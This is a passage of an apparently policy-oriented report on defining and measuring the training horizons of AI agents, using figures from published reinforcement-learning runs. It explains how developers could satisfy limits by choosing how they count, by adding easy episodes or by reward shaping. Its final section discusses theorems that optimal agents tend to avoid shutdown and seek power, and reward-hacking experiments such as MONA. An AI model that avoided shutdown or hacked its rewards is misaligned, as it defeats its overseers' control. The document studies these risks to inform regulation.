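1. It searches for the export function, opens the bug report and lists the tests, using three parallel calls.
2. It runs a program that calls the file-reading tool 40 times and prints the names of six relevant files.
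3. It launches four subagents to investigate possible causes. They send 9, 12, 15 and 20 messages, with one tool call in each, and the software passes their findings back.
4. It edits the code.
5. It runs the tests, and one fails.
6. It asks the user how to treat dates that have no time zone, and the user answers.
7. It edits the code again.
8. It runs the tests, and they all pass.
9. It submits the repair, and the grader gives a reward of 1.

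The table gives the totals under eleven counting rules. In all of them, the submission counts as a tool call and the question to the user counts as one of the main agent's steps.

| Unit | What the inspector counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | The whole attempt, up to the submission | 1 |
| Episode | Each agent's run separately | 5 |
| Turn | Messages from the user | 2 |
| Turn | Chunks of the main agent's work that end in a tool call | 8 |
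| Turn | Messages from the main agent | 9 |
| Turn | Critical steps | 29 |
| Turn | Messages from all the agents | 65 |
| Tool call | Main-agent messages with at least one call | 8 |
| Tool call | Separate calls by the main agent | 13 |
| Tool call | Those calls, plus the calls its program made | 53 |
| Tool call | Those calls, plus the subagents' calls | 109 |

The number of chunks is one less than the number of messages from the main agent, because the question to the user does not end in a tool call and so counts as part of the same chunk as the edit that follows it. The 29 critical steps are the main agent's nine plus the slowest subagent's 20.

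A limit of 50 tool calls per episode would allow this repair under two of the four ways of counting calls, and a limit of 20 turns would allow it under three of the five ways of counting turns. A developer could therefore pick a count that meets the limit without misreporting anything.

The developer could also change some of the totals without changing the repair. If the agent opened the 40 files one at a time, its own messages would rise from 9 to 48. If the program read the files with ordinary Python commands, the last two totals would fall by 40. If the developer ran ten such repairs in the same workspace before resetting it and counted everything between resets as one episode, that episode would contain 90 messages from the main agent and 1,090 tool calls.

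### Draft definitions

The definitions suggested below use the broader count where there is a choice, because an inspector can derive a narrow count from a detailed record but can't recover details the developer never recorded.

An episode is one attempt at a task during training, from when the model in training takes over until the attempt ends. Separate attempts count as one episode if the training algorithm uses a reward from one to adjust actions in another. The developer must state whether the model or a limit ended the attempt, and what carries over to later attempts.

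Under this wording, a sequence of tasks trained with a shared reward is one episode, whatever the developer calls it. The six shopping sessions would also count as one if a single reward covered them all. For replayed openings like those used for ROME, the wording specifies only that the count starts where the model takes over. It also does not cover the contact list on the phones, where training favours an action for its effect on a later episode without passing any reward back. An inspector could see that possibility from the required statement of what carries over, but not how strong the effect was.

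A turn is one model output followed by one response from the model's environment, which includes people, software and other agents. The developer must report turns for the model in training and for all models that worked on the attempt.

For the repair, a developer would report 9 and 65. Both numbers are needed to show that the agent delegated most of the work. But the definition does not limit what happens inside a turn, so a 65,000-token proof and a one-word command each count as one turn. It also assumes that the model stops and waits for a response. If an agent keeps working while its subagents report back at different times, there is no obvious point where one turn ends.

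A tool call is a single request that makes software outside the model do something and return a result. Requests sent together count separately, and requests made by a subagent or by a program the model wrote also count.

This wording gives 109 for the repair. It doesn't specify whether to count the operations that a request starts. Running the tests is one request, but it may start several hundred small programs, and one shell command that searches every file in a project does more than many separate calls would. It is also unclear whether reading a file with Python's own commands counts as a request to "software outside the model". Developers could also relabel a subagent as a tool. A research service that runs 200 searches and returns a summary looks like one call, and if another company operates the service, the developer may have no record of the searches.

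## How long are training episodes now, and what do developers report?

Published figures for training episodes range from a few turns to hundreds of turns over hours. Most of these figures are caps on episode length. Developers less often publish how long episodes actually lasted, and they count turns and tokens in different ways.

### From four turns to several hours

AgentGym-RL, by Xi and colleagues, has some of the lowest turn caps. Its models had up to 4 turns to answer a question with a search engine, 15 to find something on a website, and 20 to play a crafting game, move around simulated rooms or run simulated science experiments.

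In *VSearcher*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about pictures by searching the web. They limited each episode to 30 tool calls, 30,000 tokens including the question, and two and a half hours. Each message could contain only one tool call, so the numbers of turns and tool calls in this run are nearly equal.

The models in training may have run out of tokens well before they ran out of calls. An episode that used all 30 calls would have only about 930 tokens for each round of reasoning, request and result. The stronger model that supplied examples for an earlier stage of training had 200,000 tokens for the same number of calls. The time limit is loose, at five minutes per call, because running many episodes at once slows each of them down. It depends more on how busy the computers are than on how long the task is.

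In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customer requests by changing records in a database, with another model playing the customer. They capped episodes at 50 turns and 32,768 tokens, but they use "turn" in two ways. It means one action by the agent in their reward formula, but a round of conversation in their charts, and the agent may send several messages and call several tools in one round. The cap allows up to 50 actions under the first definition and possibly far more under the second.

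*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the size of its training data in tasks. Each item contains three to seven tasks, and later tasks can depend on the output of earlier ones.

The longest episodes come from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe software projects, such as writing a whole code repository, that last hours and take hundreds of turns. They trained Alibaba's flagship model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, with "700K tokens per rollout", which could mean a limit or a typical size. The model's score on a test of repository writing rose from 52.5% to 58.5% after 48 training steps.

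| Training run | Size of an episode | Kind of figure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | 1 turn, no tool calls, 65,536 tokens | Cap | Final answer and layout |
| Xi and colleagues, AgentGym-RL | 4, 15 or 20 turns | Caps | Final result |
| Zhang and colleagues, VSearcher | 30 tool calls, 30,000 tokens, 2.5 hours | Caps | Final answer, 1 or 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues, LOGIGEN | 50 turns, 32,768 tokens | Caps, plus charts of actual episodes | Final result, with penalties for harmful steps |
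| Zhou and colleagues, ToolVerse | 3 to 7 tasks | Range in the training data | 1 or 0 for each turn, plus credit for later turns |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 | 700,000 tokens | Stated size | Final result, or partial progress after a timeout |

The 700,000 tokens for Qwen 3.8 and the 30,000 for VSearcher may not measure the same thing. VSearcher's limit applies to the transcript, which contains each piece of text once. Wang and colleagues put long software projects at around a million tokens, but they count everything the model reads or writes at every call, including earlier text it rereads. By that method, a VSearcher episode that used all its calls and tokens would total nearly 500,000 tokens, because the model would reread a growing transcript 30 times.

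Developers use "long-horizon" in different ways, so the label doesn't help to sort these runs. Zhang and colleagues apply it to episodes of up to 30 tool calls. Wang and colleagues apply it to software repairs that take tens of turns, and use "xLong-horizon" for projects that take hundreds. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses it for the varied interactions from which the model learned to plan and correct itself. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use it in the title of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, for which they trained a customer-service agent and tested their software's memory use on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. An inspector could easily mistake that figure for the length of an episode.

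None of these figures comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they can't show how long those companies' training episodes are. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how, by mid-2026, developers were testing their flagship models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3, mainly on long agentic tasks and on work of economic value. These tests show how long a model can work, but not how long its training episodes were, because it may have learned from shorter ones.

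### Caps, averages and long tails

A cap may be far above the length of a typical episode. Zeng and colleagues plotted the number of turns, agent messages and tool calls in the episodes their models produced during reinforcement learning, and marked the mean and median of each. All three distributions have a long tail of episodes that are much longer than most. They warn against confusing these episodes with the example conversations from an earlier training stage, which may have different lengths.

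The choice of statistic matters for this kind of distribution. Suppose a developer runs 100 episodes with a cap of 50 turns. Sixty episodes last 4 turns, twenty last 8, ten last 16, six last 40, and four reach the cap. The mean is 10 turns, the median is 4, and the 95th percentile, the length that 95% of episodes stay within, is 40.

Suppose the developer raises the cap to 500, and the four longest episodes turn out to need 300 turns each. Or suppose the developer keeps the original cap and adds 900 trivial one-turn episodes.

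| Statistic | Original run | Higher cap | Extra short episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Longest episode | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Mean | 10 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Share that reach the cap | 4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Number with 40 turns or more | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the higher cap, the model practises tasks six times as long as before, but the median and the 95th percentile stay the same. The extra short episodes cut the mean by about four-fifths and the 95th percentile by nine-tenths, even though the model gets the same amount of practice on long tasks. A developer could therefore meet a limit on the mean or the 95th percentile by adding easy tasks to the run. To detect both changes, a regulator would need to know the length of the longest episode and the number of episodes above some fixed length.

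The share of episodes that reach the cap shows how much the cap distorts the reported lengths. If 4% of episodes reach it, the cap hides the true length of a few tasks, but if 60% do, even the median equals the cap, and an inspector learns little about how long the tasks would take without it.

A model can reach the cap without carrying out a long plan. In one example from Xi and colleagues, a model had to find a blue box in a set of simulated rooms. Before training, it wandered between rooms and walls until its 20 turns ran out. After training, it reached the box in 14 turns. The better agent produced the shorter episode, so an inspector couldn't tell from length alone which agent was better.

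Long episodes can also influence the model out of proportion to their number. Cheng and colleagues average the training signal over all the tokens in a group of attempts, so an episode with more tokens counts for more. Wang and colleagues average within each episode first, so every episode counts equally. In the original made-up run, the ten longest episodes contain 44% of all the turns. If every turn had the same number of tokens, those episodes would get about 44% of the weight under the token average and 10% under the episode average, before the algorithm takes their scores into account.

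### Episodes that run too long

Developers also differ in what they do with an attempt that breaks a limit. Zhang and colleagues use it to calculate advantages but don't train on its text. Suppose two of eight attempts find the right answer, four give a wrong one, and two run out of tool calls and score 0. GRPO then gives each success an advantage of +1.73. Discarding the two unfinished attempts would reduce this to +1.41. Including them therefore reinforces the successes more strongly, but the algorithm does nothing to make the text of the unfinished attempts less likely.

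The episodes a model generates can differ in length from the episodes whose text it learns from. In VSearcher, the longest attempts would appear in the log of all attempts but not in the text used to adjust the model.

Wang and colleagues let the model learn from attempts that time out, so it can learn from the first few hours of a project it never completes. Their software grades whatever work the model has left in its files, because giving every unfinished attempt the same failing score would hide differences in progress. But the training software doesn't necessarily use everything in an episode. A long project produces several transcripts, because the agent's software summarises old text when space runs out and hands some jobs to subagents. The training software selects a limited number of these transcripts.

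Technical faults also affect the record. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models, explains that its developers discard a whole group of attempts when the infrastructure fails during one of them. Such failures are linked to long or tool-heavy episodes, so comparing only the surviving attempts would give a biased average. Discarding the group avoids that bias, but it removes a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a fault on a long task and a 0.5% chance on a short one, the developer loses about a third of the long-task groups of eight and about 4% of the short-task groups.

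Developers already have most of what they would need to report these differences. The VSearcher software must identify every attempt that breaks a limit to leave it out, so it could also count them. Wang and colleagues' scheduler keeps running totals of the episodes it has queued, started and finished. Developers can also publish whole distributions of turns, messages and tool calls, as LOGIGEN does in charts, though an exact table would be more useful to a regulator.

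### Caps that change during a run

In the version of AgentGym-RL that lengthens episodes as training proceeds, Xi and colleagues raise the cap after a fixed number of training steps:

next cap = current cap + increase

Training starts with a low cap, which is raised in stages so that the model can master simple tasks before it explores longer ones. On search questions, the model trained this way scored 38.25%, compared with 34% for one trained without the staged increases. The researchers suggest that starting with a high cap fails partly because it is hard for the algorithm to assign credit among many actions, and partly because the model learns habits that coincided with success by chance.

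Suppose a run lasts 300 steps, with a cap of 5 turns for the first 100 steps, 10 for the next 100 and 15 for the rest. A declared cap of 15 would apply to only the last third of the run. The developer could declare the starting cap, the size of each increase and the steps at which the cap rose in one extra line.

Even published caps can be hard to match to a particular run. Xi and colleagues list a maximum of 4 turns for search questions in their settings, but their comparison of different caps on these questions uses 5 and 10. A regulator would need each run's configuration file as well as the general description.

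Episode lengths can also change while the cap stays the same. During VSearcher's training, the average number of web pages the model opened per episode rose steadily under the same 30-call cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to gather more evidence and check its conclusions. A single average for the whole run would not show the increase.

### Two groups or a continuum?

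Tool use divides the published runs, since R1-Zero made no tool calls and the other runs all gave their agents tools or actions. Among the agentic runs, there is no obvious place to set a threshold. Their caps include 4, 15, 20, 30 and 50, and some of Alibaba's training tasks take hundreds of turns. A threshold of 40 would separate VSearcher from LOGIGEN, although both are research projects that trained fairly small models on everyday office and search tasks. The jump from 50 to hundreds could be a real gap, but with so few runs it could just as easily reflect which developers chose to publish.

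Counting tokens changes the order, putting R1-Zero, which used no tools, above LOGIGEN and VSearcher, which did. R1-Zero's cap is about twice LOGIGEN's and more than twice VSearcher's, so a token threshold set between them would catch R1-Zero but not the other two. The published figures therefore support distinguishing episodes with tool calls from those without, but not short agentic training from long.

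That distinction is easier to apply to episodes than to models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as maths, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to match the experts' outputs, a method known as distillation. A declaration that covered only this last stage would leave out the episodes used to train the agent expert. An average over all the experts' episodes would mix maths answers with agent tasks and might describe neither.

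## What do reward delay and credit-assignment horizon measure?

Even a complete record of episode lengths would not show how distant a goal a model learned to pursue. For example, an agent might spend 40 turns repairing a program. A scoring model grades the code after every turn, and the program's tests determine a final score at the end.

The episode length is 40 turns. For the third turn, the reward delay is zero for that turn's grade and 37 turns for the tests. The credit-assignment horizon depends on the algorithm, which might apply the test score equally to all 40 turns or mainly to the last ten. The optimisation horizon could be longer than any of these. If the developer built the scoring model from records of which code caused trouble a year after release, training would reward the agent for writing code that seems likely to last a year, even though each episode takes an hour.

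The reward delay can also affect how well a model learns the same task. In the text adventure games that Wang and Ammanabrolu used, the success rate was 41% with a single reward for finishing, 58% with a reward at nearly every step, and 29% with a reward about every three steps.

### Discounting, and what counts as a step

With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, training tries to raise the discounted return:

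G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₃ is the reward that arrives three steps from now. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which engineers use as a rough horizon:

1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps

The formula 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, gives only a rough reward horizon. At γ = 0.99 it gives 100 steps, but 37% of the total weight on future rewards lies beyond the hundredth step. At γ = 1 it gives no finite number, and only the end of the episode limits the horizon.

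Those 100 steps can be 100 turns or 100 tokens, depending on the software. In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do simulated household chores with γ at 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps. Each step is a turn of up to 512 tokens, so the horizon can cover about 10,000 tokens of the model's writing. Wang and Ammanabrolu count each token as a step, and in one run they set γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 tokens. Measured in tokens, their horizon could therefore be about a hundred times shorter, even though their γ is higher.

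The discount may have hurt that run. It won 66% of its test games, compared with 78% for a run with γ = 1 and otherwise the same settings. With about 100 test games, some of the gap could be luck.

A low γ does not show that a developer wanted a short-sighted model. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) wanted their simulated robots to earn the highest total undiscounted reward. They still set γ below 1 during training, accepting some bias to reduce the noise that distant rewards add to the estimates.

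A low γ also doesn't stop a model from learning to pursue a distant reward when there is no nearer one. At the first turn of the chores, success 49 turns later is worth only 8% of its undiscounted value, but failure is worth nothing. Liang and colleagues gave no other reward apart from a small penalty for invalid commands, so there was little else to weigh against success.

### How credit gets back to the opening move

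GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, but an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, can treat each step differently. It trains a value estimate, V(s), which predicts the rewards still to come from situation s. After each step it calculates how much better or worse things turned out than the estimate predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V was 0.4 before a search and 0.7 after it, and γ is 1, the search gets a δ of +0.3 even though no reward has arrived. The method that Schulman and colleagues analysed, generalised advantage estimation, credits each step with its own δ and a shrinking share of the later ones:

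Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The δ from k steps later has weight (γλ)ᵏ. The developer chooses λ (lambda), also between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, a step gets credit only for what happens immediately, while if λ is 1, it gets credit for everything that follows, discounted by γ. The credit-assignment horizon is roughly 1/(1−γλ) steps.

Training with a short credit-assignment horizon can produce competent behaviour that lasts much longer. Schulman and colleagues taught a simulated two-legged robot to walk in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96 were among the best, and they give a credit-assignment horizon of about 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The robot learned a fast and stable gait. It helped that the robot earned a reward for forward speed at every step, and that it could stay up for the full 20 seconds by always keeping its balance for the next second.

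The chores are a harder case for a regulator because the main reward came only at the end of an episode of up to 50 turns. Liang and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.95, which gives a credit-assignment horizon of about 10 turns. In a full-length episode, a δ at the final turn would be credited to the first turn at less than 1% of its value, whereas GRPO would apply the final result to that turn at full weight.

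| Training method | Rough credit-assignment horizon | Chores completed, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Chores completed, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole episode, up to 50 turns | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| PPO | 10 turns | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| SAPO | 10 turns | 94.6% | 98.7% |

SAPO is a version of PPO in which one language model both acts and estimates value. A regulator ranking these runs by credit-assignment horizon would have put GRPO first, but GRPO produced the weakest agents.

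PPO and SAPO could do well with a short horizon because value estimates pass a distant result back to earlier situations. Suppose a task consists of five situations in a row, and leaving the last one earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that γ is 1, λ is 0, every value estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its new value. On the first attempt, only the estimate for the fifth situation rises to 1. On the second attempt, the estimate for the fourth situation also rises to 1, because the fifth situation now has a value of 1. After five attempts, the estimate for the first situation is 1, and a first move that led to a dead end would get a δ of −1.

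Every update in this example covered a single step, but training now favours the opening move that leads to a reward five steps away. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the algorithm uses one estimate to improve another. So λ limits how far a single update reaches, but not how distant a result training can optimise. The discount γ is a firmer limit, because the value estimate also discounts distant rewards, but a developer can avoid this limit too by changing the reward.

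### How a learner that ignores the future can plan for it

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper, which has the same title, cites an experiment that shows what can go wrong. Two researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

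Ng and colleagues avoid this by giving every state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and adding a bonus to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, a full circle now earns no bonus, because the gains and losses along the way cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to minus the starting state's potential. This changes every strategy's total by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the same.

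Now let the potential be V\*(s), the most that any strategy can expect to earn from s onwards. The average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then:

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = A\*(s, a)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Subtracting V\*(s), the expected return from acting as well as possible from s onwards, gives the optimal advantage A\*(s, a), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. If the reward is A\*, a learner with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, therefore picks the action that is best for the whole task. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) proves the same result for costs instead of rewards.

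A task with three states shows the effect. At the start, a user has reported a bug, and the agent can either patch the symptom, which closes the case for a reward of 1, or investigate for no reward. Once the agent knows the cause, it can fix the bug properly, which closes the case for a reward of 10. If the task's discount factor γ is 0.9, the optimal value V\* is 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start, 10 when the agent knows the cause, and 0 when the case is closed.

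| State | Action | Next state | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reported | Patch the symptom | Closed | 1 | 1 + 0 − 9 = −8 |
| Bug reported | Investigate | Cause known | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Cause known | Patch the symptom | Closed | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Cause known | Fix the cause | Closed | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

With the plain rewards, a learner with γ = 0 patches the symptom at once, because patching earns an immediate reward of 1 and investigating earns 0, but with the shaped rewards it investigates and then fixes the cause. The same arithmetic works for a 1,000-step task. The developer could truthfully declare a discount factor of zero, an informative reward after every action and a credit-assignment horizon of one step, even though the model had learned to do the whole task.

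Cutting the episode short would not necessarily help. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that if an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, H, the potential of the last state stays in the total:

shaped total = original total + γᴴΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the bug-fixing episode ends after one action, patching is best under the plain rewards, but investigating is best under the shaped rewards because it ends the episode in a state with a potential of 10. The leftover term rewards the agent for preparing for work it won't do within the episode. This also matters when a developer splits a long task into short segments for training.

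### Where would the value estimate come from?

A developer with an exact V\* would have little need for training. In practice, developers would have to approximate it, and errors in the approximation can lead a learner to lose much of the available reward. Sun and colleagues consider an estimate that is wrong by ε in every state. A learner that looks one step ahead can lose about ε × γ/(1−γ) in the worst case, while one that looks k steps ahead loses at most about ε × γᵏ/(1−γᵏ), ignoring constant factors. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.01 and the whole task is worth 1 point, the one-step learner could lose about 0.99 points and a ten-step learner about 0.09. Developers with a poor value estimate therefore have a reason to train over longer horizons.

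But an inaccurate estimate can still be useful. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) combines a smaller discount factor with a guess at the long-term value of each state. In a small test, an agent moved left or right along a line of ten positions. Halving the discount factor alone made the agent short-sighted. The paper then added a guess based on how well an agent would do by moving at random. This guess was far too low, but it rose and fell where the true values did, and with it the agent achieved the best possible result using the halved discount factor.

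They also warn that optimising a near-zero horizon from the starting state alone would not work, because the agent has to choose well in every state it later reaches. Their method still collects full-length attempts and shortens the horizon only when it updates the agent. An inspector would see long attempts in the logs but a short horizon in the optimiser's settings.

Information about distant results has to come from somewhere in training. The source can be long episodes, records of experts at work, or the judgement of a person or another model, as in MONA, a Google DeepMind method that rewards single steps according to an overseer's view of where they lead. A developer could also learn a value estimate in one run and use it in another. As with distillation, a declaration that covered only the later run would omit the long episodes used in the earlier one.

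### Moving the reward to where the agent earned it

Some methods shorten the reward delay automatically. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict the final score from the steps so far, then rewards each step by how much it changed the prediction. Suppose a successful repair scores 1 and a failed one scores 0. The predicted score is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 after the agent finds the cause, 0.3 after a bad edit, 0.9 after a good one, and 1 when the tests pass. The four steps get rewards of +0.4, −0.3, +0.6 and +0.1, which add up to 0.8, the final score minus the initial prediction.

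In the ideal case, no expected reward remains for later, so the delay is zero. The best strategy stays the same because the method changes when the rewards arrive, not what the agent has to achieve. Schulman and colleagues describe the same effect with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward at its own step and at each later step. If a developer shapes the reward with an exact value estimate, the response is zero at every later step.

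Recent methods for language agents do something similar for each turn. Zhou and colleagues check every turn of a tool-use task against a known correct solution, give it 1 or 0, and compare it with the same turn in other attempts. They then add credit for what follows:

total advantage = local advantage + 0.5 × future advantage

The future advantage comes from the discounted rewards of later turns. Suppose two attempts both get the first turn right, but only one gets the rest right. Their first turns have equal local advantages, but the successful attempt's first turn has a higher future advantage, so it becomes more likely than the other's even though both earned the same immediate reward. A wrong turn gets no credit for later successes. As with process rewards under GRPO, the reward delay is short but the credit-assignment horizon is long.

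Liang and colleagues compare SAPO with two methods that work without a known solution. GiGPO finds situations that different attempts had in common and compares what the agent did next. GraphGPO merges many attempts into a map and estimates how far each situation is from success. Both methods give each turn a separate signal, but they compute it from the results of whole episodes. An inspector who saw only the per-turn credits could mistake either method for training on short tasks.

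### Two definitions of an effective horizon

Because the settings can be misleading, a regulator might prefer a single number for how long-range the task itself is. Researchers have proposed two such numbers, both called "effective horizon", but they measure different things.

In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She defined a task's effective horizon as how much experience a model must process, on average, to show whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, meaning the time a person would need for the same amount of experience. The training compute in her forecast is proportional to the effective horizon, for which she considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

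Cotra's effective horizon depends on how informative the feedback is as well as how far ahead the agent must look. If a daily score reliably predicts the result of a month-long project, the effective horizon could be about a day. A game that lasts a minute but depends mostly on luck could have an effective horizon of many hours, because it takes many games to tell a better player from a worse one. A developer could estimate the effective horizon by altering a model slightly and counting the episodes needed to detect a difference, but the result would depend on the alteration and the stage of training. Cotra used it as an uncertain input to a forecast, and it would be a poor basis for a legal limit.

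Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give a more exact definition for tasks in which the same action always has the same result. Imagine choosing a move by trying every sequence of k actions and then, from the end of each sequence, playing on at random m times to see how well things go. If there are A possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of the following sum that reliably finds the best move:

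H = k + log_A(m)

With four possible actions, one step of lookahead and 16 random continuations, the effective horizon H is 1 + 2 = 3. The search needs 4³ = 64 trials for each move. A game of 1,000 moves can also have an effective horizon of 3 if random play reveals which moves are good.

They calculated H for 155 tasks from common benchmarks and found that it was better than earlier theoretical measures at predicting how much experience standard algorithms needed. H also predicts the benefit of reward shaping, which is a drawback for a regulator. A developer who adds a good potential function makes the task easier to learn and lowers H without changing the best strategy or its distant goal. Starting from a better-trained model can also lower H without changing the task. H therefore measures how hard a task is to learn, and even a year-long project might have a low H for a very capable model.

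It would also be hard to calculate for a language agent. Laidlaw and colleagues had tables of every state and action in their tasks, but a coding agent can write any command, and websites and people do not always respond the same way. A developer could report an estimate under stated assumptions, but an inspector would have little to check it against.

### What an inspector could find in the files

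A configuration file can contain most of the settings behind the first three quantities, but nothing in it fixes the optimisation horizon.

| Quantity | What a configuration file can show | What else an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | The cap on turns, tokens or time | Logs of actual episodes |
| Reward delay | Whether rewards come at each turn or at the end | The reward code and the times of rewards in the logs |
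| Credit-assignment horizon | The algorithm, γ and λ | The unit of a step, and the code that spreads credit |
| Optimisation horizon | Some of the settings that affect it | An argument about what the rewards and value estimates depend on |

That argument must start with the reward. If the score comes from tests at the end of the episode, the inspector can ask which earlier actions affect those tests. If it comes from a model or a person, the inspector has to ask what the score was meant to predict and over what period. The same applies to a potential function or a value estimate that the developer imported from another run. The inspector also has to know what carries over from one episode to the next.

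The settings are better evidence of a long horizon than of a short one. If the only reward comes after 200 turns, the algorithm credits the opening turn in full, and early choices affect the result, then training rewards the model for consequences 200 turns away. But a reward after every turn and a γ of zero would not show that the horizon was one turn, as the bug-fixing example demonstrates. For the agent whose code has to last a year, an inspector would find evidence of the long horizon in the description of the data used to build the scoring model, not in the configuration file or the episode logs.

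## Does training on longer tasks produce more dangerous agents?

Measuring the optimisation horizon, even exactly, would help a regulator only if agents trained over longer horizons were more dangerous. Longer training could make an agent better at carrying out long plans, including harmful ones. It could also make an agent more inclined to do things nobody wants, such as cheating on its tasks or resisting shutdown. There is good evidence that it makes agents more capable, but the evidence about what it inclines them to do is much thinner and comes mainly from mathematics and toy problems.

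### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Cohen and colleagues' argument that a long-term planner would benefit from removing human control has a mathematical counterpart. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, the best strategy for most rewards is to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a state s, they consider many reward functions R, work out the best return an agent could get from s under each one, and take the average:

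POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the optimal value and γ the discount factor, as before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

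Turner and colleagues also define "most rewards" exactly, by taking any assignment of rewards to states and considering every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single final screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other situations. Under most shuffles, the highest reward is in one of those situations, so the best long-run strategy avoids dying immediately.

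A small made-up case shows where the horizon comes in. An agent can accept shutdown and stay in that state forever, or walk down a corridor to a room with three places to settle. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the shutdown state with the first state of the corridor, so shutdown is best half the time. If γ is almost 1, only the final resting place matters, and shutdown is best only when it beats all three places in the room, which happens a quarter of the time. For a corridor of k states, the general formula is:

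chance that shutdown is best = 1/2 − γᵏ/4

| γ | Rough horizon | Shutdown is best, 1-state corridor | Shutdown is best, 50-state corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 28% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 25% | 35% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 25% | 26% |

The effect depends on how long the horizon is compared with the distance to whatever the agent would gain by staying on. A ten-step horizon produces nearly all of the effect when the corridor is short and almost none when it is long. To choose a safe value of γ, a regulator would therefore need to know what each environment offered the agent and how far away it was.

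The theorems don't give a threshold either. In environments with enough symmetry, the tendency to keep options open holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The main result about shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would gather resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier agents might still seek short-term kinds of power.

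The theorems derive power-seeking from the layout of the environment and assume nothing about instincts, so they are a good reply to critics who think fears of power-seeking come from projecting human instincts onto machines. They are a weaker guide to real training, because they apply to perfectly optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and no language agent is optimal or sees everything. Counting shuffled versions of a reward also treats all rewards alike, whereas developers try to pick good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

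### Experiments that change only the horizon

The closest thing to a direct test concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish hacks that take one step from hacks that need at least two steps working together. They trained agents in three artificial environments, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with a method that optimises only the reward for the current step. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the rewards for later steps influenced the training of earlier ones.

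The short-sighted method is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It sets γ to 0 and adds an overseer's approval, based on where the step seems likely to lead, to the immediate reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

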